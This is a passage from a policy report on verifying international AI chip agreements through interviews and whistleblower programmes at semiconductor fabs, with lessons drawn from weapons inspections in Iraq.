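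Iraq had made this problem worse in 1991 by destroying many weapons without inspectors present and without keeping adequate records. It declared that it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed all of it, but could not prove that it had destroyed it. In February 2003, it gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who had helped destroy chemical weapons. Blix thought interviewing them would be useful, but they would have been recalling events from 12 years earlier. After the invasion, an American-led search found no stockpiles.

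How much a lack of findings should reassure anyone depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a violation if there was one. Suppose they start with a probability *p* that a violation exists, and their interviews would reveal it with probability *d*. If they find nothing, the remaining probability is

*p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)*

If inspectors put the probability of a violation at 50 per cent before the interviews, and the interviews have a 20 per cent chance of revealing one that exists, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 44 per cent. If the interviews have a 90 per cent chance of revealing it, finding nothing lowers the probability to 9 per cent. Interviews with a government minder in the room are probably closer to the 20 per cent case.

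If a fab shredded its rejected dies without witnesses, inspectors would be in a similar position. The staff might truthfully describe the shredding years later, but nobody could tell from their memories whether 3 million dies were shredded or 2.9 million.

### Interviews under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a more limited right. They may interview any of a plant's staff to establish relevant facts, but only with representatives of the host state present. The representatives can object to a question they consider irrelevant. If the chief inspector insists that the question is relevant, the inspectors submit it to the host state in writing. The inspectors can record any refusal in their report.

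Interviewing employees with a government official present works for technical questions, such as how a machine operates or why a tank is empty, but an employee is unlikely to confess to a treaty violation in front of that official. A fab agreement could copy the convention's rule for most questions asked on the production floor, where escorts would be present anyway to manage access and protect trade secrets.

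The agreement would also need to provide for private interviews, and these should be routine. If inspectors spoke privately only to people they suspected of knowing something, the invitation itself would put those people at risk.

### Whom to ask in a fab

Each employee sees only part of production, so inspectors would have to match their questions to the job.

| Employee | Claim to check | Sample question | Compare the answer with |
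|---|---|---|---|
| Mask handler | No unapproved designs | Which mask sets left the store last week? | Mask inventory and lithography logs |
| Process integration engineer, who makes the production steps work together | Chips contain the on-chip measure | What changed in this product since its approval, and who signed? | Design approvals and sampled dies |
| Test engineer | The on-chip measure works | What happens to a chip that accepts an expired licence? | Test program and test maps |
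| Scrap operator | Rejected dies do not leave | Who collected the last batch, and what did it look like? | Seals, photographs and destruction records |
| Shipping clerk | No unauthorised shipments | Did anyone change a delivery address this month? | Exit counts and recipients' records |
| Production planner | Declared capacity | How many AI wafers could you start if all phone orders stopped? | Machine counts and old production plans |

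Inspectors should choose most interviewees by role and the rest at random. Suppose 100 of a fab's 2,000 employees know about a violation, and each has a 10 per cent chance of giving it away in an interview. Thirty interviews with randomly chosen employees would have only a 14 per cent chance of exposing it. If choosing by role meant that half the interviewees knew, the chance would be 79 per cent. Some random interviews would still be worthwhile, because an operator could prepare employees in obvious roles, such as mask handlers, but overlook others who know, such as cleaners.

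Suppose a fab's records list 25 AI wafers as broken inside an etching machine one night in March. To check this, inspectors could separately ask the technician, the scrap operator and the planner about that week, without showing them the record first. An accident of that size would have stopped the machine, so the technician should remember the repair and the maintenance log should list it. The scrap operator should remember a box of fragments, and the planner should remember ordering replacements. If the technician remembers an ordinary night and the log shows the machine processing other wafers, someone may have taken 25 good wafers, enough for about 1,575 dies of the H100's size.

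Honest people also forget things and confuse dates, especially after several months. Inspectors should check a contradiction further before accusing anyone. They might be more suspicious if all three employees described the accident in the same words.

### Proposals for protected reporting

Employees need a safe way to report violations. Scher and Thiergart propose asylum for those who do, interviews in neutral places, and reporting channels that would work even under intense state surveillance. They rate both interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, since neither needs new technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would extend whistleblower protection to people who report AI chips diverted from monitoring or made without the required security features.

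*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for interviews. It warns that encrypted messages do not protect an employee whose government has a camera in the room or has tampered with the computer. Instead, the agreement would require companies to send relevant employees regularly to a nearby office guarded by the inspecting body. All visits would last the same length of time, so nobody could identify a whistleblower by the length of the conversation.

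TSMC has around 100,000 employees, so sending all of them to interviews would be impractical. Baker and colleagues would concentrate on the most relevant employees and let others use anonymous online channels if the state is not watching them closely. A company might hold back people who know too much, or send impostors. To detect this, inspectors could look up employees' publications, ask them about their work, and compare the number of staff with what is normal for the job. The impostors could also report the deception.

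Some employees would have useful information without realising it. A mask handler who had used 12 mask sets might not know that the fab had declared only ten. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read the declarations that concern their work on a supervised computer. Representatives of both sides would be in the room but could not see the screen. Their example involves an AI developer's code, but the same arrangement would suit a fab's mask list or its record of destroyed dies. To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree beforehand on which topics employees could discuss.

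Harack and colleagues consider a system that would reveal even less. Each employee would only answer yes or no when asked whether there had been a violation, and the inspectors would receive the combined answers later. This would protect the company's secrets, but the result might be of little use. If each of 200 employees at an honest fab had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly answering yes, there would be an 87 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Even a correct yes would give the inspectors no idea where to look, so they would at least need to ask for a place, a date or a type of product.

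Scher and Thiergart also suggest tracking key specialists. They estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and that a country would struggle to build state-of-the-art chip production without such people. The inspecting body could periodically ask senior engineers where they work. If 30 lithography engineers left a declared fab and none would name their new employer, inspectors would have reason to look for a hidden plant.

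Harack and colleagues think monitoring relevant people is probably infeasible. A state could provide details about many employees without proving that the list was complete, and might consider even their home or work addresses sensitive. They argue that advanced AI hardware is much easier to account for than everybody who knows a secret. That seems right for verifying compliance, but a list of specialists could still help inspectors decide where to search, although it would miss newly trained engineers and could make the people on it targets for foreign spies.

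### How easily a state could silence its staff

A violation inside a large fab would be hard to keep to a few people. Baker and colleagues interviewed someone with experience in chip manufacturing, who said that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks. The company's software requires approvals, several layers of staff have to sign off on the change, and the finished chips are tested for anomalies.

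The formula for sampling chips also applies here if each person who knows about a violation decides independently whether to report it. If each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report is 95 per cent when 300 people know, but only 18 per cent when 20 do. A state therefore has a strong reason to divide up the work so that few people know about the violation. Most employees in a fab could process a secret order without knowing what the chip was for or that it was unauthorised, as TSMC's staff may have done with the dies that reached Huawei.

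Threats can also frighten the whole workforce, so the chances of different people reporting are not independent. Harack and colleagues point out that a state could hire loyal staff, keep those who know about a violation away from the programme, and privately threaten people or their families. They conclude that whistleblower programmes can be useful in open fields such as academic research, but not for verifying rules on militaries or secret government projects. By that reasoning, whistleblower programmes would be more useful at a commercial fab in a democracy than at a state-run fab making chips for the army.

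Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, but they too say it is unclear how effective interviews and whistleblower programmes would be. In their plan, each is a largely independent layer of verification that could confirm compliance on its own if fully implemented. Each would also strengthen the technical checks, since anyone who helped to defeat one could later reveal it. They warn that both methods could become less effective as AI takes over more of the work. Fabs are already highly automated, and a state would have fewer people to silence if machines also handled scrap and shipping.

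The experience in Iraq supports some of this pessimism. International pressure persuaded a few scientists to talk to inspectors alone, but some of the biggest revelations came from defectors, who could speak only after leaving the country. Kamel's death shows what the others risked. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 after being promised a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days. Any offer of asylum would have to last for life and cover the whistleblower's family. Even then, parents or siblings who stayed behind could face retaliation.

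Offering asylum or money can also attract false reports. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German officials that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories while he was seeking asylum in Germany. Powell used the story in his speech to the Security Council in February 2003. A few days later, UN inspectors visited the site Curveball had described and found a wall where trucks would have had to pass. He admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

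Baker and colleagues propose paying rewards only for reports that inspectors can independently confirm. A similar American programme for reports of securities fraud paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. A fab employee could make a report easier to check by including the serial number of a machine or the number on a wafer carrier. Inspectors should be cautious about reports from people working for a competitor, which might benefit from a halt in the fab's production.

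Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who cannot confirm a report first ask the host state for clarification, then examine the suspicious area more closely. At a fab, they could sample more wafers from one production line or interview everyone on a particular shift. They should include other lines and shifts so that their choice does not reveal who made the report.
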